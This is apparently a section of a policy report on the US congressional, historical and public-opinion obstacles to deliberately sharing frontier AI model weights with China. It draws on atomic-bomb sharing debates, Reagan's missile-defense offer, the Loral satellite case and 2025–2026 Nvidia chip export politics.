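Both parties support tighter controls, for partly different reasons. Republican China hawks such as Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, worry mainly about the Chinese military. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, puts more weight on corporate behavior. When Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified before her committee, she said the main questions were how he had put profits ahead of national security and why the government had let him (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking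 Committee*). Scott, a Republican, sounded much the same at that hearing, saying that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Democrats also have a partisan reason to oppose a transfer. In September, while Trump was meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, Senate Democrats including their leader, Chuck Schumer, held a news conference on export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In November, Schumer called for all three chip bills and accused Trump of failing to deal with foreign espionage, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). Some of that pressure might ease under a Democratic president, but Republicans would then have a similar reason to attack.

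Members who oppose transfers hold key positions in Congress. The Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees handle export controls, and four of the six sponsors of the Senate's AI Overwatch Act are on the member list in *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, Senate Banking's notice of the December hearing. Speaker Mike Johnson, who strongly influences which bills reach the House floor, told reporters in November that a consensus was growing for limits on chip exports.

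Few members of Congress now argue openly for selling advanced chips to China, and resistance to the three bills comes largely from the White House and the industry. Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bills even as conservative groups, including Heritage Action, pressed House leaders to pass them. Huang has argued that blocking Nvidia would hand the Chinese market to local competitors. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to keep the chip measures out of the defense bill for the industry's sake.

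Supporters of chip sales would not necessarily support sharing a frontier model. They argue that chip sales earn money for American companies and keep Chinese customers dependent on American products. A free copy of the weights earns nothing, and the recipient doesn't have to come back for more. The proposal for deliberate sharing would therefore probably start with even less support in Congress than chip sales have.

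### How often the president wins

Congress's ability to stop a transfer is arguably weaker than it seems. In 2025 sponsors tried to add another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, to the defense bill, but Nvidia got it removed with White House support. Banks told Huang in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. The AI Overwatch Act had nearly unanimous support in committee in January 2026 but was still not law in early December, and BIS licensed chips for China that year under its own policy.

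Large majorities can also shrink once a president objects. In November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a possible veto-proof majority for tighter controls. It also quoted Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, who acknowledged that his party's interest might fade under pressure from Trump. Cramer expected the investigations to continue anyway under "Chairman Elizabeth Warren", apparently referring to the Congress that meets in January.

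Congress has not passed a law specifically on model weights either. Its votes on chips are strong, though indirect, evidence that it would oppose giving weights to China. Members who object to selling China chips are unlikely to welcome giving it a model trained on them. The lack of a law may simply mean that no American company has tried to hand over its best closed weights, so Congress has had no such transfer to oppose.

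Whether Congress can stop a transfer depends as much on timing as on votes. Congress took from January to December to bring the AI Overwatch Act close to passing, while a laboratory could copy its weights to Beijing in an afternoon. If the transfer needed no license and BIS chose not to send a letter, Congress could do little about the first copy except impose political penalties on those involved. A joint laboratory would be far more vulnerable because it would need chips, money, Treasury approval and the cooperation of officials for years, and its opponents could attack it in every defense and spending bill during that time.

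## Earlier American attempts to share technology with a rival

Congress has never voted on giving a frontier model to China, so the evidence for how Washington would react comes from older technologies. In 1945 the cabinet debated approaching the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defense with the Soviet Union, and in the 1990s American companies launched satellites on Chinese rockets. Opponents at home objected each time, but they had the most influence over the satellite launches, which involved the least dangerous technology of the three.

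### The atomic bomb, 1945 and 1946

Five weeks after Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson urged President Truman to make the Soviet Union a direct offer. According to the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), the United States would stop making and improving atomic bombs if the Soviets and the British did the same. It would lock away its existing bombs, provided that none of the three governments used one without the others' consent. It might also exchange future advances in civilian atomic energy with both countries.

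Stimson expected the Soviets to build a bomb within four to twenty years, and thought the exact date mattered less than whether they would be cooperative by then. He thought that if the Americans kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work faster. He accepted that an early approach might help them get the bomb a little sooner. He had earlier doubted it was safe to share anything with a police state, but by September he had decided that demanding internal reforms first would only cause resentment. Goldstein and Salib reason similarly about frontier AI.

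Stimson did not propose telling the Soviets how to build a bomb. His successor stressed this in the *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, which endorsed the plan in full.

The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September. According to the notes published by the Truman Library as *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson argued that the United States had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson feared that the country would give everything and receive nothing. Attorney General Tom Clark wanted to keep carrying a big stick, and Agriculture Secretary Clinton Anderson wanted to hold on to the secret. Six others agreed with Stimson outright. A seventh agreed but wanted to wait six months, and two more supported the delay. Truman said he was considering only an exchange of scientific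 knowledge and had no plan to give away industrial methods.

In *The Politics of Failure*, an MIT thesis on public opinion and arms control, Graham (1989) states that most of the domestic cabinet opposed international control at this meeting. The notes don't support this claim, although several of Stimson's supporters ran agencies and were not full cabinet members. The stronger opposition came from people who were absent or said little. Secretary of State James Byrnes was in London, and Navy Secretary James Forrestal promised to send his views in writing.

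Within a day, newspapers were carrying a distorted version of the story. The New York Times reported that the cabinet had considered a proposal by Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret*, which carried the report abroad. In the cabinet notes, Wallace only asks whether to follow a line of bitterness or of peace, and remarks that nobody can restrain science. Graham blames the leak on opponents of international control and argues that it forced supporters to explain that they did not want to give the secret away. Naming Wallace, a prominent liberal, probably also helped the opponents. Stimson, a Republican who had served under Taft and Hoover, would have been harder to portray as soft on Moscow.

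#### What the public wanted

In late 1945, most Americans opposed sharing the secret of making atomic bombs. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946), a compilation of surveys, reports that 73 percent wanted the United States to keep the secret in September and 71 percent in October, while 14 and then 17 percent wanted to put it under United Nations control. Yet in the October release, only 22 percent thought the country could keep the secret, and 65 percent expected other nations to develop bombs themselves. In a Fortune poll published in November, about two-thirds expected another country to do so within five years without American help.

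The public was much less hostile to international control itself. When pollsters asked what the country should rely on for defense, 48 percent chose a world organization that could stop anyone from using atomic bombs, and 43 percent chose America's ability to build better ones. Eberhart (1947) reported on long interviews from the following summer that help explain the difference. People overwhelmingly opposed giving the United Nations control over the bomb, but most of them thought this meant giving the secret to foreign countries. Many had just said that other countries would soon have the bomb anyway, and they saw no conflict. A third of the public could not say what the United Nations was for.

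The evidence doesn't settle whether the polls decided the policy. Graham, who analyzed 131 questions from 39 surveys, argues that when more than 70 percent of the public agrees, a president stops taking the alternatives seriously. He cites Truman's memoirs, in which Truman wrote that turning the bomb over to Russia "was not a matter for discussion". Truman's own convictions and the objections of the Army and Navy could explain that position as well as the polls do. Graham also reports that polling came up at the September cabinet meeting, though this doesn't appear in the notes.

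On 8 October Truman told reporters that the United States would not share its know-how even with its allies. Other countries that wanted to catch up would have to do it "on their own hook", according to the transcript from the Truman Library (1945).

Two days later, Byrnes told his colleagues that he would plead with the president not to push for international consultations, because he wanted to settle the peace first. Forrestal asked whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper". The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) also record his worry that Americans were increasingly pressing for international control. At least some of the resistance therefore came from officials who distrusted international control themselves and feared that the public might support it.

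#### The law that followed

Truman opened negotiations, which the public supported. In 1946 his government proposed an international authority over atomic energy, and the financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan at the United Nations. Baruch had toughened it beforehand, partly by insisting that no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviets wanted everyone to ban and destroy atomic bombs first, while the Americans wanted to keep theirs until inspections were working, and the two sides never reached an agreement.

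Meanwhile, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed that August. It barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. It also created a category called restricted data, which covered the making and use of atomic weapons and the production of their fuel. Anyone who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the act as the first American statute to set up a program restricting the spread of information. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which broke while the bill was in committee, pushed the senators toward secrecy.

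The Act made no exception for allies, and few members of Congress knew about the secret wartime agreements with Britain when they voted on it. Britain had been a partner in the wartime project but was now cut off, so it built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. In October 1951, Congress passed *Public Law 235*, which allowed some restricted data to go to other nations with presidential approval. Full cooperation with Britain resumed in 1958. Current law, *42 USC 2161*, still forbids exchanges of restricted data until international safeguards are in place, except for cooperation that Congress has authorized elsewhere in the statute.

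American politics thus made it nearly impossible to give the Soviets the know-how, but Stimson hadn't asked for that. International control failed more because the two governments distrusted each other than because of American politics. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, and a friendlier American proposal probably would not have stopped it. Soviet agents, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had also passed detailed designs to Moscow before the cabinet met to debate sharing the secret, and its members did not know about the leak.

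#### Why weights are different from bombs

The comparison with AI is weakest on what the recipient would need to use the technology. Truman told reporters that the know-how would do other countries no good without the industrial plant and engineering to use it, and the American program had cost more than $2 billion. The weights of a frontier model are the finished product, and China, which already has many chips, could copy them to its data centers on the first day. Stimson could propose a staged exchange that would stop if the Soviets cheated, but most of the value of model weights moves in the first transfer.

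The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all fissionable material and of nearly every plant that could produce it in quantity, so no company could have given the Soviets a bomb. The leading American AI models, by contrast, belong to private companies, which may not need a license to send the weights to some Chinese firms. Congress replaced improvised secrecy with a statutory ban less than a year after Hiroshima, when the government already controlled the technology.

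### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program for a shield against nuclear missiles. Within days he suggested that a future president could offer the system to the Soviet Union to prove that the United States did not want it for an attack. The Soviets feared that it did, because a country with a working shield could strike first and use the shield against whatever missiles its enemy had left.

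Reagan meant the offer seriously and kept returning to it. He raised it with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who did not find it credible, according to the Nuclear Museum. In a July 1986 letter, Reagan proposed a procedure for sharing. Both countries would limit themselves to research and testing for about five years. After that, a country wanting to deploy a shield would have to present a plan for sharing its benefits and for eliminating ballistic missiles. If the two countries could not agree within two years, either could deploy on its own.

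At their summit in Reykjavik that October, the two leaders came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons. The summit broke up over Gorbachev's demand that both countries confine work on space-based defenses to the laboratory for ten years, a condition described in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Reagan's final offer was to stay in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses for ten years while continuing the research, development and testing it allowed, according to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986).

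When Reagan again promised to share SDI, Gorbachev said he could not take the promise seriously. He said Washington would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery, and that sharing SDI would amount to a second American revolution.

Gorbachev's objection was a good one. The United States and its allies restricted the sale of many computers and machine tools to the Soviet bloc, and Reagan's administration had fought its European allies over equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Any transfer of SDI would have needed approval under the same licensing system. Gorbachev could not know from one president's promise what the licensing officers, Congress or the next president would do in the 1990s. Chinese officials could raise the same objection today if an American president offered them a frontier model while BIS was tightening controls on the chips needed to run it.

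#### Opposition at home

Walter Mondale, Reagan's opponent in the 1984 election, attacked the offer in a televised debate. He pointed out that the United States had long restricted Soviet access to high technology because the Soviets were behind, and said he would not let them have this technology. Sixteen days later, Reagan carried 49 states. Voters had many other concerns, but the result shows that a president with a strong anti-communist reputation could make such an offer in public and still win reelection.

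Officials in Reagan's own government also objected. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the arms control agency, later recalled warning him that this would be an enormous transfer of technology and that the Soviets could learn from it how to defeat the system. The objection was technical as well as political. To share a shield in any useful way, the Americans would have had to reveal how its sensors and computers distinguished warheads from decoys, which would have been useful information for Soviet missile designers. Reagan's staff mostly kept the idea vague, and nobody produced a plan for what the United States would hand over or when.

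Few accounts of the summit mention that Congress, in the defense law of December 1987, barred the transfer to the Soviet Union of military technology developed with SDI money. The president could lift the bar for a particular transfer by certifying to Congress, at least 15 days ahead, that it served the national interest and was meant to maintain peace. This was milder than the 1946 Act because the president could allow a transfer without a vote in Congress.

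Domestic opposition in the United States mattered indirectly, by giving Gorbachev a reason to doubt the offer. It did not decide the outcome, because he rejected the offer before anyone in Washington had to carry it out, and the dispute over testing would have remained even if he had believed it.

The case is an imperfect guide to AI because the missile shield did not exist. Reagan was promising to share something that engineers might or might not build years later, so the offer was easy to make and impossible to check. An American laboratory, by contrast, could send China a working model this week, and Chinese engineers could test it the same evening. Testing would remove some of the uncertainty Gorbachev faced, though the engineers still would not know whether the laboratory was holding back a better model. The political risk would also be much more immediate, because an official who approved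 the transfer would be sharing technology that already existed.

### American satellites on Chinese rockets

The satellite case is closer to AI in that private companies wanted the exchange and the government had approved it. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the United States was short of rockets for commercial launches, and in 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let China launch American-built satellites. The Chinese were not supposed to learn anything from the satellites, so Americans were to guard them until launch, and the companies needed licenses for any technical help they gave.

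The law that suspended munitions licenses for China after the Tiananmen killings also covered satellites, so exporting them to China required a presidential waiver. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton both granted waivers for individual projects. In 1996 Clinton moved licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which was friendlier to exporters.

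#### The crash and the review

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral veered off course and hit a hillside about 22 seconds after liftoff. China reported six deaths. The insurers of the next satellites wanted outside experts to confirm that the Chinese had found the cause, so a committee led by a Loral engineer, with members from Hughes and other companies, reviewed the Chinese investigation.

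The Chinese engineers had blamed one part of the rocket's guidance unit. The committee thought their explanation did not fit the flight data and urged them to examine another part, where they later found the fault. In May 1996 Loral sent the Chinese a draft of the committee's report without the required license. The company reported this to the State Department the following month and called it a mistake.

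China's space rockets and long-range missiles came from the same industry and used related technology, so advice that made one more reliable might help the other. How much it helped is disputed. A 1997 Pentagon review concluded that the episode had harmed national security. Defenders of the companies replied that missiles and satellite launchers have different guidance systems, and that Chinese engineers would probably have found the fault themselves.

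#### The scandal and the statute

The matter was largely confidential until April 1998, when the New York Times reported that Clinton had approved another Loral launch in China while the Justice Department was investigating the company. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, was one of the largest donors to the Democratic Party. Republicans suspected that Clinton had traded security for money, which he denied. Investigators never established that the donations had bought his approval of the launch.

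In June the House voted 409 to 10 to create a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. Its five Republicans and four Democrats approved their report unanimously. They concluded that Loral and Hughes had passed on information that made Chinese rockets more reliable, and accused China of stealing designs for American nuclear warheads. Scholars at Stanford later criticized the public version for factual errors and for inferring more than the evidence allowed.

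In October 1998, Congress used the annual defense bill to put commercial satellites back on the munitions list from March 1999, which returned their export licensing to the State Department. Clinton objected to the provision but signed the bill. The Cox Committee finished its classified report in January 1999 and published a version that May. Congress therefore acted on the accusation and on what was already public about the review, not on the committee's findings.

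The law applied to every destination. A company selling a satellite to a buyer in France now needed a munitions license for the sale and often for the technical discussions beforehand. Launches of American satellites in China soon stopped. Loral had already built ChinaSat 8, the satellite covered by Clinton's 1998 waiver, but could not send it to China. A European rocket launched it in 2008, under a different name and for a different owner.

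European manufacturers began to advertise satellites free of any American parts that would require a munitions license, and China launched some of them from 2005 on. The American share of the satellite market fell, though a slump in telecommunications and better European competitors also contributed. In 2012 the State and Defense departments advised Congress that most commercial communications satellites did not need to be on the munitions list. Congress gave the president authority to remove them from the list in January 2013, and the change took effect in late 2014, more than 15 years after the original law. The new law kept a ban on exporting satellites to China or launching them there, and that ban, like the Wolf Amendment, has lasted.

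Politics decided much of the outcome in this case. Loral did send technical advice without a license, and a government with no election to worry about would still have punished the company and tightened supervision. But Congress could have done that without making it harder to sell satellites to France. The donations, the presidential waiver and the pending investigation turned a licensing violation into a test of loyalty, and almost no member wanted to fail it.

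#### How far the satellite comparison goes

An approved partnership on AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a laboratory had permission to send a Chinese company one model, and the model then failed. The laboratory's engineers would want to help, as the engineers in 1996 did, and a few emails about training methods could reveal more than the model itself. The companies would probably also face an inquiry into their political donations.

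Yet the satellites were never meant to be transferred to China. Guards could watch them until launch, and Washington could end the program by refusing to allow the next one. A laboratory that shared model weights would be giving away the protected item permanently. The satellite companies also had a clear commercial reason to use Chinese rockets, which were cheap. A laboratory that gave its best model to a competitor would find it harder to show what it got in return, and a suspicious committee might guess at its motives.

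### The locks on nuclear weapons

The case of permissive action links seems to point the other way. These are coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States began installing them in the early 1960s, first on weapons stationed in Europe. Americans had good reason to want the Soviets to have something similar, because a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted.

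RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary on AI safety cooperation, states that the United States shared the technology for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. The public evidence that it shared ideas is stronger than the evidence that it shared devices. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference, partly in the hope that the Soviets would adopt the concept. In 2007 the New York Times, reporting on American help for Pakistan's nuclear security, cited officials who said that Washington had shared ideas about such safeguards but not the technology. Sharing ideas is much less than giving Moscow a working lock or its circuit diagrams, which would have fallen under the ban on exchanging restricted data.

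On this evidence, the case looks more like publication than deliberate sharing as defined here. McNaughton could explain the principle publicly, and no official had to sign a license naming a Soviet recipient. That may be one reason the episode caused so little political trouble at home. The subject was also too obscure to become a campaign issue.

Washington was more cautious with Pakistan. RAND reports that American policymakers withheld the locks because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, which could increase the overall danger. The commentary also says that a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered cooperation with both Pakistan and China, even though circumstances favored sharing. Neither explanation depends much on domestic politics.

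RAND sees the same difficulty in AI. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it more helpful and polite, but the same method can make it follow the Communist Party's line. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to carry them out. RAND therefore suggests that the United States avoid technical cooperation with China for now and instead discuss topics such as incident reporting and risk management.

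The locks on nuclear weapons are a useful precedent for sharing safety methods, since each country gains if the other has fewer accidents, but a much weaker one for sharing a frontier model. An American could describe a lock to a Soviet scientist without giving the Soviet Union more bombs, whereas a laboratory cannot send China the safety training in its best model without sending the rest of the model too.

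## What officials and companies pay for appearing to give technology away

As far as the public record shows, no American official has approved sending a frontier model's weights to China, so nobody has measured the political consequences of doing so. The closest recent case is the Trump administration's decision in 2025 and 2026 to let Nvidia sell Chinese companies the H20 chip, and then the much more powerful H200. Members of both parties accused the administration of giving away an American advantage, but the sales went ahead.

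### The terms of the chip sales

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, making it slow enough to meet the 2023 export limits. In April 2025 the government required a license for it anyway, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use. The administration changed its mind in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales of such chips to China.

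That bargain was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids fees for license applications. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia's general counsel considered the government's share illegal (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal*, 2026).

Trump demanded a larger share of revenue for the H200, announcing on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to "approved customers" in China if 25 percent went to the government. ArentFox Schiff's legal alert *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) suggests that the government used a tariff to collect its share without breaking the ban on fees. Factories abroad make most of the chips, so the government charges a 25 percent duty when they enter the United States on their way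 to China.

The January 2026 rule that moved these chips to case-by-case review attached many conditions, which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) summarizes. For any one product, the computing power sent to China can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. If it rents them out, it also needs BIS's permission before passing model weights trained on them to a user not named in the license.

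Officials mainly defended the sales by saying the chips were old. Commerce Secretary Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, and the administration reportedly planned to keep China's purchases about 18 months behind the state of the art. Phillips-Robins and Tan, two Carnegie Endowment researchers, respond in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) that American chips are so far ahead that an old one still beats anything China makes. By their figures, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip. They calculate that the cap could still permit as many as 2 million sales. They would allow some exports, but would base the limits on the quality of Chinese chips instead of the age of American ones.

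An official could defend sending China a year-old model in the same way. But that defense would not apply to Goldstein and Salib's proposal, because an old model would not create the parity they want.

### What the criticism changed

Republicans objected early to selling AI chips to China. John Moolenaar of the House China committee complained to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in July 2025 that Nvidia's H20 chip outperformed Chinese chips. He later proposed allowing chip exports to China only while American data centers had at least ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones.

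Democrats made their most public attack in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race" and was the first president to bargain away export controls. Elizabeth Warren objected to letting technology executives near the negotiations. A White House spokesman replied that the same Democrats had done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technology flow abroad, Roll Call reported. He also called Trump's export controls the most rigorous in modern history. The administration would find it hard to keep claiming to be tougher than its critics after handing over a frontier model.

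The Commerce Department still approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies by November 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) takes these figures from license records published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 of the chips, and Alibaba could buy 75,000. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are Baidu and BYD, which were also approved to buy chips. The Defense Department added some buyers to the list only after Commerce had approved their licenses, but the committee could still publish their names beside the approvals.

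Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than the government approved. H200 sales there made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in its second quarter. Licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the third quarter, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, those sales amount to just under 100,000 chips.

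Nvidia then stopped the shipments itself, although the government had not withdrawn its approval. It announced this in November, during the 11 days between its chief executive's resignation over a spy scandal and his return, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). So it took a scandal about something else to make the company pause sales that had continued through most of a year of criticism of the policy.

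The criticism produced the bills now headed for the annual defense law and helped make the license records public. It may also have shaped the conditions in the January rule, which came out five weeks after Trump's announcement, but BIS might have wanted a cap and testing anyway.

Lutnick has suffered the most visible political damage of any official. In November senior White House officials discussed whether to push him out, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter. A Republican senator, John Kennedy, called on him to testify about enforcement, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). He was still in office in early December. Lawmakers were also angry that the administration had refused to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies, and they doubted that it was monitoring Nvidia's exports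 properly. An official could have faced both complaints without approving any sale, so Lutnick's troubles don't show how much approving one hurts an official.

### What voters say about selling AI technology

Several organizations have polled Americans on related questions. American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants a complete ban on advanced chip sales to China, commissioned a YouGov survey. The Chicago Council, a foreign policy research group that does not campaign for such a ban, published *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026). AIPI's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) and a survey by ARI (2025) come from advocacy groups that favor more regulation of AI. The polling company Verasight published *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided*.

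| Pollster | Date and sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Compass | 1–5 May 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Sell China no AI chips, only less advanced ones, or the most advanced ones? | None 58%, less advanced 33%, most advanced 9% |
| Chicago Council | March and May 2026, two surveys of just over 1,000 adults each | Prohibit US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China? | 69% in favor |
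| AIPI | 18 June 2026, 1,023 likely voters | Higher priority for AI chips and technology: helping US companies sell more, or restricting sales when national security needs it? | Restrict 64%, sell 25%, not sure 11% |
| ARI | February 2025, 2,075 respondents | Restrict chip sales to China to prevent it from developing advanced AI? | Agree 73%, disagree 10%, don't know 18% |
| Verasight | 9–15 April 2025, 1,000 adults | Approve of policies that restrict China's access to critical technologies, such as AI? | Approve 40%, neither 44%, disapprove 17% |

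The wording seems to matter a lot. ARI first told people that China relies on American-designed chips to build its models, and it included a reason for restricting sales in its question. Verasight gave no reason and let people choose a neutral answer, which 44 percent did. The surveys were only two months apart, but they asked about somewhat different things, so the comparison is rough. Still, many Americans apparently have no firm opinion until they hear an argument. AIPI's question is also easy to agree with, since few people would oppose restricting sales "when needed" for national security.

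The American Compass poll gave respondents the arguments on both sides, so its result is more useful than its sponsor's campaign might suggest. However, it offered no "not sure" option on chips and told respondents that the United States was far ahead. Even among Democrats, who were friendlier to China on most other questions, 50 percent favored a total ban, while 38 percent favored selling older chips and 12 percent favored selling the best ones. Among Republicans, 67 percent favored the ban. The Chicago Council found a wider gap between the parties, with 87 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats in favor of prohibiting sensitive sales.

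The public is open to dealing with China in general. In the same American Compass survey, 66 percent wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi that would increase economic cooperation, and 12 percent wanted a hard line. The Chicago Council found 72 percent support for lowering tariffs in exchange for Chinese purchases of American farm goods. A president could probably sign a broad agreement with Beijing with little political damage, then face a backlash once opponents pointed to the technology in it.

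None of these pollsters asked about giving China an AI model. The closest available guide is the 9 percent who would sell China the most advanced chips, and support for giving a model away might well be lower. But it might be higher if the pollster explained that the purpose was to prevent a war. Similarly, Americans in 1945 opposed sharing the secret of the atomic bomb but were open to putting the bomb under international control.

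Polls like these measure opinion, which hurts a politician only if people vote on it. Voters often ignore this kind of issue. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) cites a Pew survey from just before the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, in which 83 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the treaty. The public's dislike of technology sales is reasonably well documented, but it is an assumption that a president would lose votes by approving one.

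### Whether a hawk would pay less

Richard Nixon had built his career on anti-communism before he visited Beijing in 1972, and political scientists have long asked whether a dove could have made the same trip. Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the idea with survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. In the spring of 2017, they described a fictional American president of 2027 to a representative sample of 1,200 citizens (Mattes and Weeks 2018). Respondents read that the president was either a hawk or a dove, and either a Republican or a Democrat, with both traits assigned at random. They all read that relations with China were very tense and that the Arctic was a flash point. Half then read that the president had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and canceled exercises there, while the other half read that he had changed nothing.

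Compared with doing nothing, conciliation raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12. Mattes and Weeks then told respondents how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, while the dove was still less popular. Respondents trusted a hawk's judgment that conciliation served the country and were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

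These are the only figures here that directly measure the political penalty a president faces for a conciliatory act, and they come from an experiment that used a single paragraph about a fictional president. Real presidents face months of attacks from the other party. A president can also send troops back to the Arctic if China cheats, but cannot take back model weights after sharing them. The penalty for sharing a model could therefore be larger for both hawks and doves, though the experiment does not measure how much larger.

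Kreps, Saunders and Schultz studied the Senate's side of the problem with a mathematical model and two pairs of arms treaties. In their model, each politician gets a benefit U from military spending:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of resources the country spends on its military, and f is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for everything else, and the second is the influence from being strong relative to the rival. A hawk has a high g and values that influence more.

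Suppose the rival spends 10 percent and the United States spends 15. A dove with g = 0.4 would ideally spend 10 percent, and a hawk with g = 0.9 would spend 20. The dove would like to cut spending even if the rival cheats. If the dove becomes president and proposes a treaty, senators can't tell whether secret intelligence shows the rival to be trustworthy or the president just wants to spend less. They don't have this doubt about the hawk, because the hawk would want to spend more if the rival were going to cheat.

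A dovish president can get around this by winning over a hawkish senator who has seen the intelligence. Other senators will trust that endorsement even if they know the president made a concession to get it, because a sufficiently hawkish senator would not support a dangerous treaty in exchange for a concession. Kreps and colleagues call the concession a ratification premium. Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble getting their arms treaties ratified. Jimmy Carter was close to a deal that traded higher defense spending for the SALT II treaty when a series of crises ended the treaty's chances, and Barack Obama got New START ratified by agreeing to a major modernization of the nuclear arsenal.

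On this account, a dovish president could propose sharing AI but would have to win support from someone like Tom Cotton, the hawkish chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Offering more money for American weapons might work. Tighter chip controls, the concession China hawks most often ask for, would defeat the purpose, because China would need the chips to run the model. The president would also need to make concessions only if the transfer required votes in Congress, and one approved by the Bureau of Industry and Security might not.

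Trump seems closer to the hawk in these studies, after years of tariffs and hard bargaining with Beijing, and the H200 sales fit the prediction that such a president can make some conciliatory moves without much political damage. They don't confirm it, since no dove has approved the same sales under the same conditions. The advantage may also shrink if leaders regularly act against type, because Kreps and colleagues note that the labels then lose their meaning. In his September speech, Schumer tried to change which label voters apply to Trump.

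The prospects for a deal also depend on the other country's leader. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) compares the end of the Cold War with the peace between Egypt and Israel. Ronald Reagan and Menachem Begin needed hawkish reputations to persuade voters. Mikhail Gorbachev and Anwar Sadat faced no real elections, so they were free to act on their wish for better relations, and that wish made them attractive partners. By this reasoning, an American offer to share AI would be most likely to succeed if a hawkish president made it to a Chinese leader known for wanting cooperation.

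### What a laboratory risks

The most obvious risk for a laboratory is losing government contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. No laboratory has tried to share a model with China, so it is unknown how the government would respond. But the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of its models, so offending the government is a real risk.

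Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the government imposed a license requirement on the H20. A laboratory that only sells access to its models has no unsold chips to write off, but a letter like the one Anthropic received in June could force it to take its newest models off the market.

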